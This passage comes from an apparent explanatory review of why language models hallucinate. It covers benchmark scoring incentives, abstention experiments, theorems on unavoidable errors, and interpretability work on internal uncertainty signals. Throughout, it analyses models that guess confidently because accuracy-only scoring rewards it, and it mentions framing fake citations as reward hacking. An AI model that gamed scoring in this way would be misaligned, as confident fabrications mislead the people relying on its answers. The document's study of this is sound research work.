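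Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and OpenAI chose them for their influence. That is the right way to find out what developers compete on, but it doesn't show how the whole field grades models. For example, the HELM project runs a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but the test isn't on the flagship leaderboard. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, and most models had calibration errors above 70% at the time. But reporting calibration error doesn't replace a penalty for wrong answers, since a model can be perfectly calibrated and still often wrong.

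This also explains why OpenAI doubts that another hallucination test would help. In its paper, OpenAI contrasts hallucination with the habit of opening every reply with "Certainly", which one test can correct because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. Learning to abstain, however, lowers a model's score on almost every other benchmark. Existing hallucination tests have also attracted little interest, according to the Stanford report that OpenAI cites.

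### Remedies that already exist

The incentive argument would matter little if developers had no methods to adopt, but *I-CALM* (2026) lists several existing kinds. Some train a model to abstain, some give it a special output that means abstention, and others leave the model unchanged and add a filter that withholds risky answers.

The best evidence that such methods go unused because of scoring is a test by Kalai and colleagues of a double check, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. They tried it on four leading models of late 2025 and repeated the test with the penalty for wrong answers stated in each question. The table gives average points per question. In the last three columns, a wrong answer loses 1 point.

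| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, double check | Penalty unstated, no check | Penalty stated, no check | Penalty stated, double check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the double check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on the stated-penalty scores. Adding just one instruction that told the models about the penalty, with no double check or new training, also raised every score. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

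The same experiment contains the best evidence against calling the problem solved. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the double check. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but still so rarely that always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. Stating the penalty in the question gets a model to use its confidence estimates when deciding whether to answer, but those estimates may still be too high.

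Another argument is that developers have neglected a set of trainable skills. A careful person doing a difficult calculation notices a doubt, stops and checks the result another way, largely out of habit. Models that write out intermediate steps can do the same, and they often write "wait" before reconsidering, but they don't do these things reliably when it matters. This may be because people seldom write down how they manage their own thinking, so pretraining offers few examples. If so, training aimed at these habits might bring quick gains.

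This argument has some support, since OpenAI cites earlier evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right. If the information is there and the model doesn't use it, teaching the model to use it looks more like engineering than discovery. But better self-checking would also raise accuracy, which every laboratory already wants, so scoring rules can't explain why developers would neglect it. Developers may have overlooked it, or they may have tried it and found it harder than it looks.

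### Why a laboratory might wait

A laboratory could know all this and still put off the remedy, partly because leaderboards put whichever company adopts it first at a disadvantage. In the table above, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are level at 49%. If OpenAI alone had adopted the double check, GPT-5 would have dropped to 42% and trailed by seven points. If xAI alone had adopted it, Grok 4 would have dropped to 36% and trailed by thirteen. Each company would get a better accuracy score by not adopting it, whatever its rival did. A stated penalty of 1 point would make adopting it the better choice, again whatever the rival did. Real companies don't compete on one test, but the example shows how a change to the scoring could succeed where an appeal to individual laboratories would fail.

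User preference is another reason. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that OpenAI's proposal would reduce hallucinations but harm the product. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Tangermann reports Xing's view that people like a confident answer even when it is wrong. Xing expects that many users would soon give up on ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance on just 30% of questions.

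This may be true of some users, but OpenAI has already taken part of the risk. It released gpt-5-thinking-mini although the model declined 52% of SimpleQA's questions. Those questions are much harder than the ones people ordinarily ask a chatbot, so the model's users presumably see far fewer refusals. We would need to know how often people ask questions that the model can't answer, and how they react when it says so. Xing's argument is most convincing for casual use. A lawyer who has filed an invented citation would probably accept many refusals to avoid filing another.

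Xing also expects the change to increase computing costs dramatically, but the increase depends on the remedy. The extra calls in the double check would be a large expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom pay nothing. An instruction that states the penalty adds only a sentence, and a model trained to abstain may need no extra calls. OpenAI also argues that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

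A laboratory may also put off teaching its models to say "I don't know" because it hopes that later models will know the answers or find them on the web. OpenAI gives this hope some support by reporting that some models come close to 100% on SimpleQA. But it also points out that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search, and search doesn't prevent miscalculation. More knowledge can even make abstention harder. A small model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in that language, but a model that knows some Māori has to judge which questions it can answer.

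Not all of these reasons for delay support the claim that the problem is easy. Users' dislike of a remedy would be a real drawback, whereas the disadvantage of moving first blocks a remedy that everyone might be glad to have.

### Does the laboratory control its own rewards?

The most serious difficulty for this reply is that any laboratory can change its own training. Public benchmarks may give no credit for "I don't know", but a company that cares about hallucinations can reward that answer privately, and apparently some already do. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than its predecessor's. Anthropic, as Kalai and colleagues note, has reported a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one.

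A defender can say that these exceptions show how quickly errors fall when a company gives them priority, and that a laboratory must balance a private reward against everything else it wants from a model, including good public scores. But the exceptions also weaken the claim that public benchmarks are the obstacle. If OpenAI could reduce errors this much without new benchmarks, we need another explanation for why it didn't reduce them further. Perhaps it chose the balance of answers and abstentions that it thought users wanted, or it may have wanted to reduce errors further and not known how.

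Private rewards are also easy to get wrong. *CalibraRL* (2026) observes that a reward for correctness alone treats a hesitant error and a confident one alike. Rewarding accurate confidence, the obvious correction, can fail badly. In the experiments in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the Brier score alone reduced a model's accuracy from about 9% to 0%. A model can earn an almost perfect Brier score by giving wrong answers and stating almost no confidence in them. Other rewards in the same experiments raised accuracy, so the difficulty can be overcome, but a laboratory can't just add a penalty for overconfidence and expect the right behavior.

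It also isn't clear how much of the problem incentives cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's analysis names two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but doesn't separate them by experiment. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that incentives amplify hallucination that would occur anyway. If that is right, better scoring would remove only the added part. OpenAI answers that a model can always abstain, but the model then has to recognize when it should.

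### Is a fix with a price still easy?

The double check discards right answers as well as wrong ones, so critics can fairly object to calling it a fix. With it, GPT-5 lost about 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 30 wrong ones. That trade is worth it for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good (7 ÷ 30 is 0.23). The corresponding thresholds, calculated from the published scores, are about 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these figures includes the cost of the extra calls.

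For medical or legal questions, almost everyone would accept those terms. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may not, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds and a right one saves her the search. This suggests that the remedy is fairly easy for some products and a real compromise for others, such as general chatbots, where any single default will annoy some users.

However, part of the measured loss comes from abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told models explicitly how errors would count, the GPT-5 model that so often abstained became more accurate than o4-mini. If a model can guess on request and abstain otherwise, users don't have to choose between a model that guesses and one that abstains.

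But users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could do very well on a test when told that it will lose 9 points for a wrong answer, and still guess in ordinary conversation. The laboratory would still have to choose how cautious the model should be when the user hasn't specified, or train it to infer this from the question. Teaching a model to distinguish an error that is a nuisance, such as an invented meaning for an acronym, from one that could kill someone, such as an invented load limit for an elevator, takes much more than rewriting the scoring rules.

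### Can an incentive problem be hard?

The problem could still be hard even if the technology were simple. Someone has to persuade the designers of many benchmarks to change their scoring, which would make it harder for them to compare new results with old ones. The designers must also agree on a penalty for wrong answers, and a sensible penalty depends on how the model will be used. OpenAI thinks explicit confidence thresholds make this easier, because even an arbitrary threshold is fair if it is included in the test instructions.

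There is reason for optimism about coordination because, according to OpenAI's survey, the field pays attention to relatively few of the hundreds of accuracy-based tests OpenAI mentions. The two leaderboards the survey examined shared three benchmarks. A handful of leaderboard operators could therefore change most of what developers compete on. They wouldn't have to write new questions, since the proposal adds an instruction to the old ones.

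But a change that is easy to describe can still take years if nobody is responsible for making it. Knowing that the obstacle is coordination rather than technology is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot next year. It matters more to a regulator or a large customer, who could insist on error penalties without waiting for a research breakthrough.

### What the reply predicts

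The claim that laboratories haven't tried hard enough can explain almost any amount of failure after the fact. We can make it testable by asking what should happen once the benchmarks that laboratories advertise start penalizing errors.

If the reply is right, we should see developers adopt the existing remedies quickly and errors fall within a few model releases, without any major new idea. Accuracy shouldn't drop much on questions that tell the model to make its best guess, because the model would have learned to withhold guesses without losing knowledge. Models should also abstain about as often as the stated threshold requires. When a question sets t at 0.9, more than 90% of the answers a model gives should be right, and its score should be above zero, unlike the scores of the four models of late 2025.

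If the difficulty is mainly technical, penalties for wrong answers should instead lead models to decline many questions they could have answered, while their remaining answers still contain too many confident errors. Scores would rise toward zero, which any model can reach by refusing every question, but models would have trouble getting much above it. A laboratory could hide this by reporting only the lower error rate, so a fair test has to report accuracy and abstention as well.

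If the scoring is to blame, laboratories that already penalize errors in their internal tests should do better than the others on these measures, even before public leaderboards change. If the main leaderboards adopted penalties and models still scored below zero at t = 0.9 two or three years later, that explanation would no longer be plausible.

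## The mathematical case that some errors are unavoidable

Better scoring can remove only the errors that a model was able to avoid. Since 2023, several groups have proved that certain kinds of model can't avoid some errors, however developers design or train them. Each proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, so its relevance to the chatbots people use depends on whether those chatbots meet them.

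### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assumed very favorable conditions. Each training document contains at most one such fact, none of the facts is false, and the model writes freely instead of responding to a prompt. Even then, they proved that with a probability of at least 99%,

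hallucination rate ≥ F − M − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, F is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by n, and M measures miscalibration in a special sense discussed later. The bound also requires a regularity condition, roughly that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others.

F comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, including 200 whose species appears only once on her list. She should expect about a fifth of the birds she sees next to belong to species she hasn't recorded.

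The same reasoning works for birthdays. Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. OpenAI's 2025 paper calls this 20% share the singleton rate. If users ask about the same mix of people, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday the model never saw. A pretrained model that always answers can only guess at these, and on average 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong. Even if it has memorized every birthday in its training text, it gets about 0.2 × 364/365 of all questions wrong, or 19.9%.

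These errors concern people who are missing from the text altogether. The model has seen the birthdays of the 200 people who appear once and may remember them. Those 200 only help to estimate how many people are missing.

The bound also does not cover some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles appear many times in a large body of text, so there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. There is also no statistical reason for it to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. Those errors need a different explanation, such as a model too small to store all its training data, and a different remedy might remove them.

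### From judging text to writing it

OpenAI's paper extends this result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". It also gives a more general reason for the errors, by comparing writing with an easier task. In this task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid, a classifier sees a mixture of valid texts and random errors, half of each, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are E possible errors, it accepts a text as valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/E. With V for the number of valid texts, the paper proves that

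rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − V/E − δ

where δ is again a measure of miscalibration.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false text, the model gave that text a probability above 1/E, and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid text, the model gave too little probability to something that people write. In a calibrated model, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability as they do in real language. Each valid text among them has a probability of 1/E or less, so together they contribute at most V/E to that total, and the rest must come from errors.

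In the birthday example, a classifier can do no better than a coin toss at distinguishing true birthdays from false ones for the 20% of people it never saw, so it is wrong on 10% of the whole test. Doubling that error rate gives 20% again.

For arbitrary facts, the paper's exact bound with N training examples and at least E wrong answers to each question is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

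With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the example above, although a fifth is still the best estimate. With the same singleton rate and δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Real training sets are large enough that this matters little. The 2025 version is also much tighter where there are few wrong answers. There are 364 false dates for each true birthday, so the third term of the 2023 bound is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than a singleton rate of 20%. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364, or about 0.005.

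The older result depends on its regularity assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds, shows that without one of them the error term grows with the size of the training text. Once the text is large enough, the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

The general inequality also gives lower bounds for errors not caused by missing facts. Some of these bounds result from a poor model and disappear with a better one. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they couldn't use a pronoun earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". Such a model errs at least half the time on a pair of sentences that differ only in that pronoun, but a model that uses more of the sentence doesn't have this problem. In a newer example from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's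 reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. By contrast, no model of any size can decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, so a model that always offers a decryption will nearly always be wrong.

### Why the bound applies to pretraining

In these theorems, calibration concerns how likely the model is to produce various texts, not the confidence it states. The term δ measures the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the responses it is fairly likely to produce and the total probability of those same responses in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, if the two totals differ, raising or lowering those probabilities together can improve the model's predictions, and training will usually find such a simple improvement.

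Suppose post-training, which has a different aim, teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it hasn't seen. The model then puts all its probability on responses it considers likely. If the training text always gave a date, those responses account for only 80% of it, so δ is 0.2. The bound becomes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

The same model could report its confidence with perfect accuracy. So a proof that calibrated models must hallucinate does not conflict with the advice that models should express calibrated uncertainty, because "calibrated" means something different in each.

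A large δ doesn't ensure that a model avoids errors. If the model instead picks one random date for each stranger and puts all its probability on that date, δ is again about 0.2, but the model still gets about a fifth of the questions wrong. The theorem shows only that a model has to depart from the statistics of its training text to avoid these errors, and developers still have to make it depart in a way that does so.

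### A wrong answer for every computable model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much broader claim without assuming calibration. They imagine a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and some computer program could produce all the answers. A model hallucinates in such a world if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one question wrong. They prove that any computable model hallucinates in some such world.

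The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some computable collection, at every stage of training, and list all the questions. Then choose the correct answers so that each model is wrong about something:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no |
| Model B | yes | yes | no |
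| Model C | no | no | no |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The correct answer differs from model A's on question 1, model B's on question 2 and model C's on question 3, and the lists of models and questions can go on forever. If answers can be longer than "yes" or "no", the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of every model listed so far. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, because it is wrong on every question from its own place in the list onward.

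The weakness of this argument is that what counts as true in the formal world depends on the models. Applied to a pocket calculator, the theorem yields a world in which the calculator is wrong, perhaps because the correct answer to 3 + 8 is 12, but nobody would call that a defect in the calculator. Xu and colleagues argue that their result covers real models because the formal world is part of the real one. But the errors matter only if people ask those questions and the formal world's answers are also true in the real world.

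They use the same argument against abstention. They write that a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, it will hallucinate in some formal world. The calculator also answers sums that nobody has typed into it before, and its answers are correct in the only world where people use it.

Xu and colleagues are more convincing when they name particular problems. No existing model could list every 100-letter string of As and Bs in a reasonable time, because there are more than 10³⁰ of them. Other problems they name, such as deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula, are intractable in the worst case if a conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is right. These examples are good reasons to check a model's answers in logic and mathematics. But a model can decline such requests, and Xu and colleagues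 accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information about the truth from a database or another tool.

They also use the result about infinitely many errors to answer the objection that the errors might be negligible. The result doesn't answer this objection, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They add in the subtitle that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with language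 models in practice.

### The same argument when a model may abstain

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how much of the computability argument still holds if a system may say "I don't know". A system that always says this never errs, so the question is how much a system can answer without making any mistakes.

A statement in a formal theory of arithmetic may be provable from the axioms, refutable, or neither. Imamura shows that no program can respond to every statement with "yes" if it is provable, "no" if it is refutable, and "yes", "no" or an abstention if it is neither. If a program could, the statements it answered "yes" to would form a set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable, and a computer could decide what belongs to it. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists.

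A program can search for a proof and a refutation of a statement at the same time and answer as soon as it finds one. It will never be wrong, and it will eventually settle every statement that has either, but it will search forever if a statement has neither. With a one-hour limit, it always responds and is still never wrong, but it has to abstain on statements whose proof or refutation takes longer to find. A longer limit reduces these abstentions, but no limit eliminates them.

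This result comes closer than anything in Xu and colleagues' paper to proving that good abstention is hard, because the truth no longer depends on the model. But it covers only undecidable questions, so it doesn't apply to everyday ones such as what an elevator's load limit is. Nor does it apply to simpler theories such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle settle every statement, however slowly. Imamura also cautions that a worst-case theorem doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

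### Producing only valid text, and all of it

Another group of theorems treats the model as a learner in a game. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a language as any infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements. An adversary picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner has to produce a new string from the same language, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded. The learner wins if everything it produces from some point on is valid.

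Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that a learner in this position usually can't work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can still always learn to produce valid strings, as long as the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how both can be true. Suppose every string is a whole number, and the candidate languages are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all whole numbers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". After seeing every number from −5 to 20, the learner can safely generate 21, because 21 belongs to every candidate that fits. It can continue upward forever without a mistake, but it can't determine whether −6 is valid.

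The general algorithm also works by being cautious. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it as keeping a sequence of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and picking strings from one far along the sequence. Early on, it picks from candidates that are too broad and produces invalid strings. After enough examples, the true language is in the sequence and every later candidate is a subset of it, so the algorithm produces only valid strings, but these may come from an ever smaller part of the true language.

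Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could learn to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that no algorithm can do this for most collections of languages. If a generator could, someone could check which strings it can produce, compare them with the candidate languages and identify the right one. Gold and Angluin had already shown that such identification is impossible for those collections. The check works for any system that produces text one piece at a time, so the theorem covers today's language models whatever their architecture.

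In the example with whole numbers, if every whole number is valid, a learner that waits to see each negative number before using it will always leave out infinitely many valid ones. A learner that uses −6 without having seen it is wrong if the valid numbers start at −5. More correct examples can never show whether there is a lowest valid number, because the next example might always be lower.

A single invalid example can be enough to determine where the numbers start. If −6 is labeled invalid, they must start at −5. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees strings labeled invalid can achieve both validity and full coverage for any collection whose languages can be numbered. They suggest that post-training feedback, which marks some of a model's answers as bad, may matter for this reason. Here too, the impossibility applies to a learner that sees only correct text.

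The standard of success is also very strict. Full coverage means that the model can produce every valid string it hasn't already seen, which is more than anyone needs from an assistant. And the model fails if it can produce even one invalid string, even if it would do so only once in a trillion attempts.

### Whether "inevitable" is the right word

Kalai and Vempala warned in 2023 that readers shouldn't take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's paper states that it is inevitable only for base models, before any post-training. Even that is not strictly true, because the paper shows that a base model could avoid errors by copying out its training documents, though it would then be a poor model of language. Yet in the post that announced the paper, OpenAI called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models", and other researchers still call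 them inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), which appeared a month later, ties the claim to an open world, usually understood as one where questions can always arise that no existing data cover.

OpenAI's denial that errors are unavoidable depends on the system being able to abstain, as in its example of a system limited to a calculator and a database. A natural objection is that a useful assistant has to answer most questions and abstain on the ones it would get wrong, so it must be able to identify those questions in advance.

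This reply is stronger for some kinds of question than for others. For birthdays, a model needs to track only whether the person's birthday appeared in its training text. A database can check its own records instantly, and no theorem prevents a language model from doing the equivalent, though experiments would have to show whether models do. In formal arithmetic, Imamura's theorem rules out perfect abstention, but a cautious program can still avoid every error. Popular misconceptions may be the hardest case in practice, because they will be familiar from the training text. OpenAI's bounds don't cover this case, because they assume that the training text contains no errors.

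*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) starts from an impossibility theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which itself identifies abstention as a way to avoid the errors. The paper proposes the same remedy for several separate failures of reasoning models: a model should abstain when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. It says that a single change that cured all of these failures without any form of abstention would refute its argument. Developers may, however, be training their models away from this remedy. The paper cites a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, covering 20 datasets, on which training models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average.

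### What the theorems imply about difficulty

The strongest of the five things people may mean by "easy" or "hard" is that no method could succeed. The theorems support this only if success means never being wrong while also answering every question or covering every valid statement. If a model may abstain, they support the weaker claim that a remedy exists but takes away something users value, though they don't show how much.

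The theorems also can't explain why a released model makes as many errors as it does. They didn't rule out the drop of about two-thirds in SimpleQA errors between OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and they don't set a minimum error rate for the next model.

In the birthday example, a model that abstains on everyone it hasn't seen avoids errors on 19.9% of questions and gives up lucky guesses on only about 0.05%, or one right answer for every 364 wrong ones. With the double check that Kalai and colleagues tried, GPT-5 gave up about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because models can often guess with much better odds than one in 365, and abstaining gives up those right answers. The rest comes from the model's failure to distinguish facts it has learned from fabrications. These theorems don't establish whether developers can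 fix that failure.

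## Whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

People who call reliability an easy problem and people who call it a hard one first disagree about whether a model's internal processing differs measurably between the answers it gets right and the ones it makes up. A model needs such a difference to abstain at the right moments. If the difference exists, developers only have to connect it to what the model writes, which sounds like engineering. If it is missing on the errors that matter, training the model to express doubt won't help much, because the model would have nothing to base the doubt on.

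### Four ways to look for a signal

The method that needs the least computation uses token probabilities. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer, and a low result suggests uncertainty. But the result depends on wording as well as content. When asked where a composer came from, a model may divide all its probability among "Vienna", "from Vienna" and "the Austrian capital", so each answer has a low probability even though all three name the same city.

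Researchers can also ask a model to judge its own answer. They can have it state its confidence as a percentage, or they can show it the answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model gives to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 results with the second method, and OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, were early grounds for optimism, but more recent results are less encouraging. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others, found that models usually report less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers is often still high, so it does not reliably separate the two. Chat training may be part of the reason. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained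 to follow instructions are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and grouping answers that imply each other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups, using the formula −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If six of ten answers say that a composer came from Vienna, three say Prague and one says Graz, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when they all agree to ln 10, or 2.30, when they all differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would give ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

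Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. They train the probe using questions whose answers they already know. A probe can find information that never affects what the model writes, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

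In 2025, Anthropic researchers partly traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, decides whether to answer a question. They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular idea, and mapped how the features strengthen or weaken one another. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognize the name and declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active, which seemed to turn on by default for any user's question. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

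The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism also explains a mistake that nobody induced. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the features for familiar names and known answers, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So in this case a familiar name overrode the default refusal, although the model had no correct paper to offer. Familiarity is a poor stand-in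 for knowledge when the model recognizes a person's name but has little information about them, though it is a reasonable one for a name like Batkin.

Anthropic's account is incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked usually had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers also studied only a few prompts.

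Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the same decision more systematically in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). They asked both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary fact. Just before the model began to write, they compared its highest score for any token that would start an ordinary answer with its highest score for any token that would start an admission of ignorance. They call the difference between these scores the margin, and its sign matched whether the model went on to answer or admit ignorance 97.6% of the time.

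The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favored answering 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

To find the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the two kinds of component in a transformer's layers. They tuned all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every gate toward open in one run and toward closed in another. A component counted as promoting answers if its gate stayed open when pushed to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed when pushed to open. About 5% of components in a typical model met one of these tests. Those promoting answers tended to be in earlier layers and those promoting abstention in later layers, where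 their effect was often too weak to reverse the decision.

Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but decline more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). The sum of the two rates barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.2%, so the amplification merely exchanged one kind of mistake for the other.

Reading the components separately worked much better. A small neural network given each component's activity as a separate input made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It also declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. A similar network given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time, so the useful information was concentrated in the circuit. The circuit-based network also beat the margins on two sets of questions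 not used in its training, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

This is good evidence that models contain information about unanswerable questions that they fail to use. It doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Giving a false birthday for a real person is one such error. A model can detect that a fact is missing from a passage by reading it, but may have no comparable way to detect that a fact is missing from its memory.

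*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found unexpressed doubt about answerable questions too, though only in small models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. The models rarely chose it, but adding it often made them switch to another answer. On one set of difficult questions, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to some other option. Treating every switch as an abstention cut the average error rate from 40% to 20%, but it also discarded about 9 of the 60 right answers per 100 questions. Each combination of model and dataset had only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

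### What post-training does to the signal

Many researchers think post-training makes models lose a signal that base models have about when they are likely to be wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, for example, argues that instruction tuning and training on human preferences damage calibration, even when they raise accuracy, because developers generally don't measure calibration.

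A controlled comparison suggests that the effect of post-training on confidence depends on the method. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. The first copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token, a method called on-policy distillation. The researchers measured confidence by how sharply each model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next tokens.

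They tested whether the model's confidence before it began reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, and whether its confidence in finished solutions helped to choose among them. For the second test, they compared an ordinary majority vote over many solutions with a vote among only the 10% in which the model was most confident. The table shows averages across four sets of problems.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
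|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before it started reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail, but its confidence in finished solutions was the most useful of the four. The distilled model's confidence was instead useful at the start and misleading by the end, when it had become more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

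In this experiment, reinforcement learning moved the useful signal to a later stage instead of erasing it, so a developer who checked only the earlier stage would conclude that it was gone. This gives some support to the view that engineering can fix the problem. However, the experiment covers only one small model and only mathematics, where a long solution gives a model many chances to run into difficulty. The result may not hold for recalling a fact such as a birthday, which involves no comparable steps.

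Developers can also train a model to signal how likely it is to be right. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models the same question with different amounts of evidence, such as a patient's history with or without scans. They sampled several answers in each situation and recorded how often the model was right. They then trained the model to choose "answer" over "seek more information" with a probability that matched that frequency.

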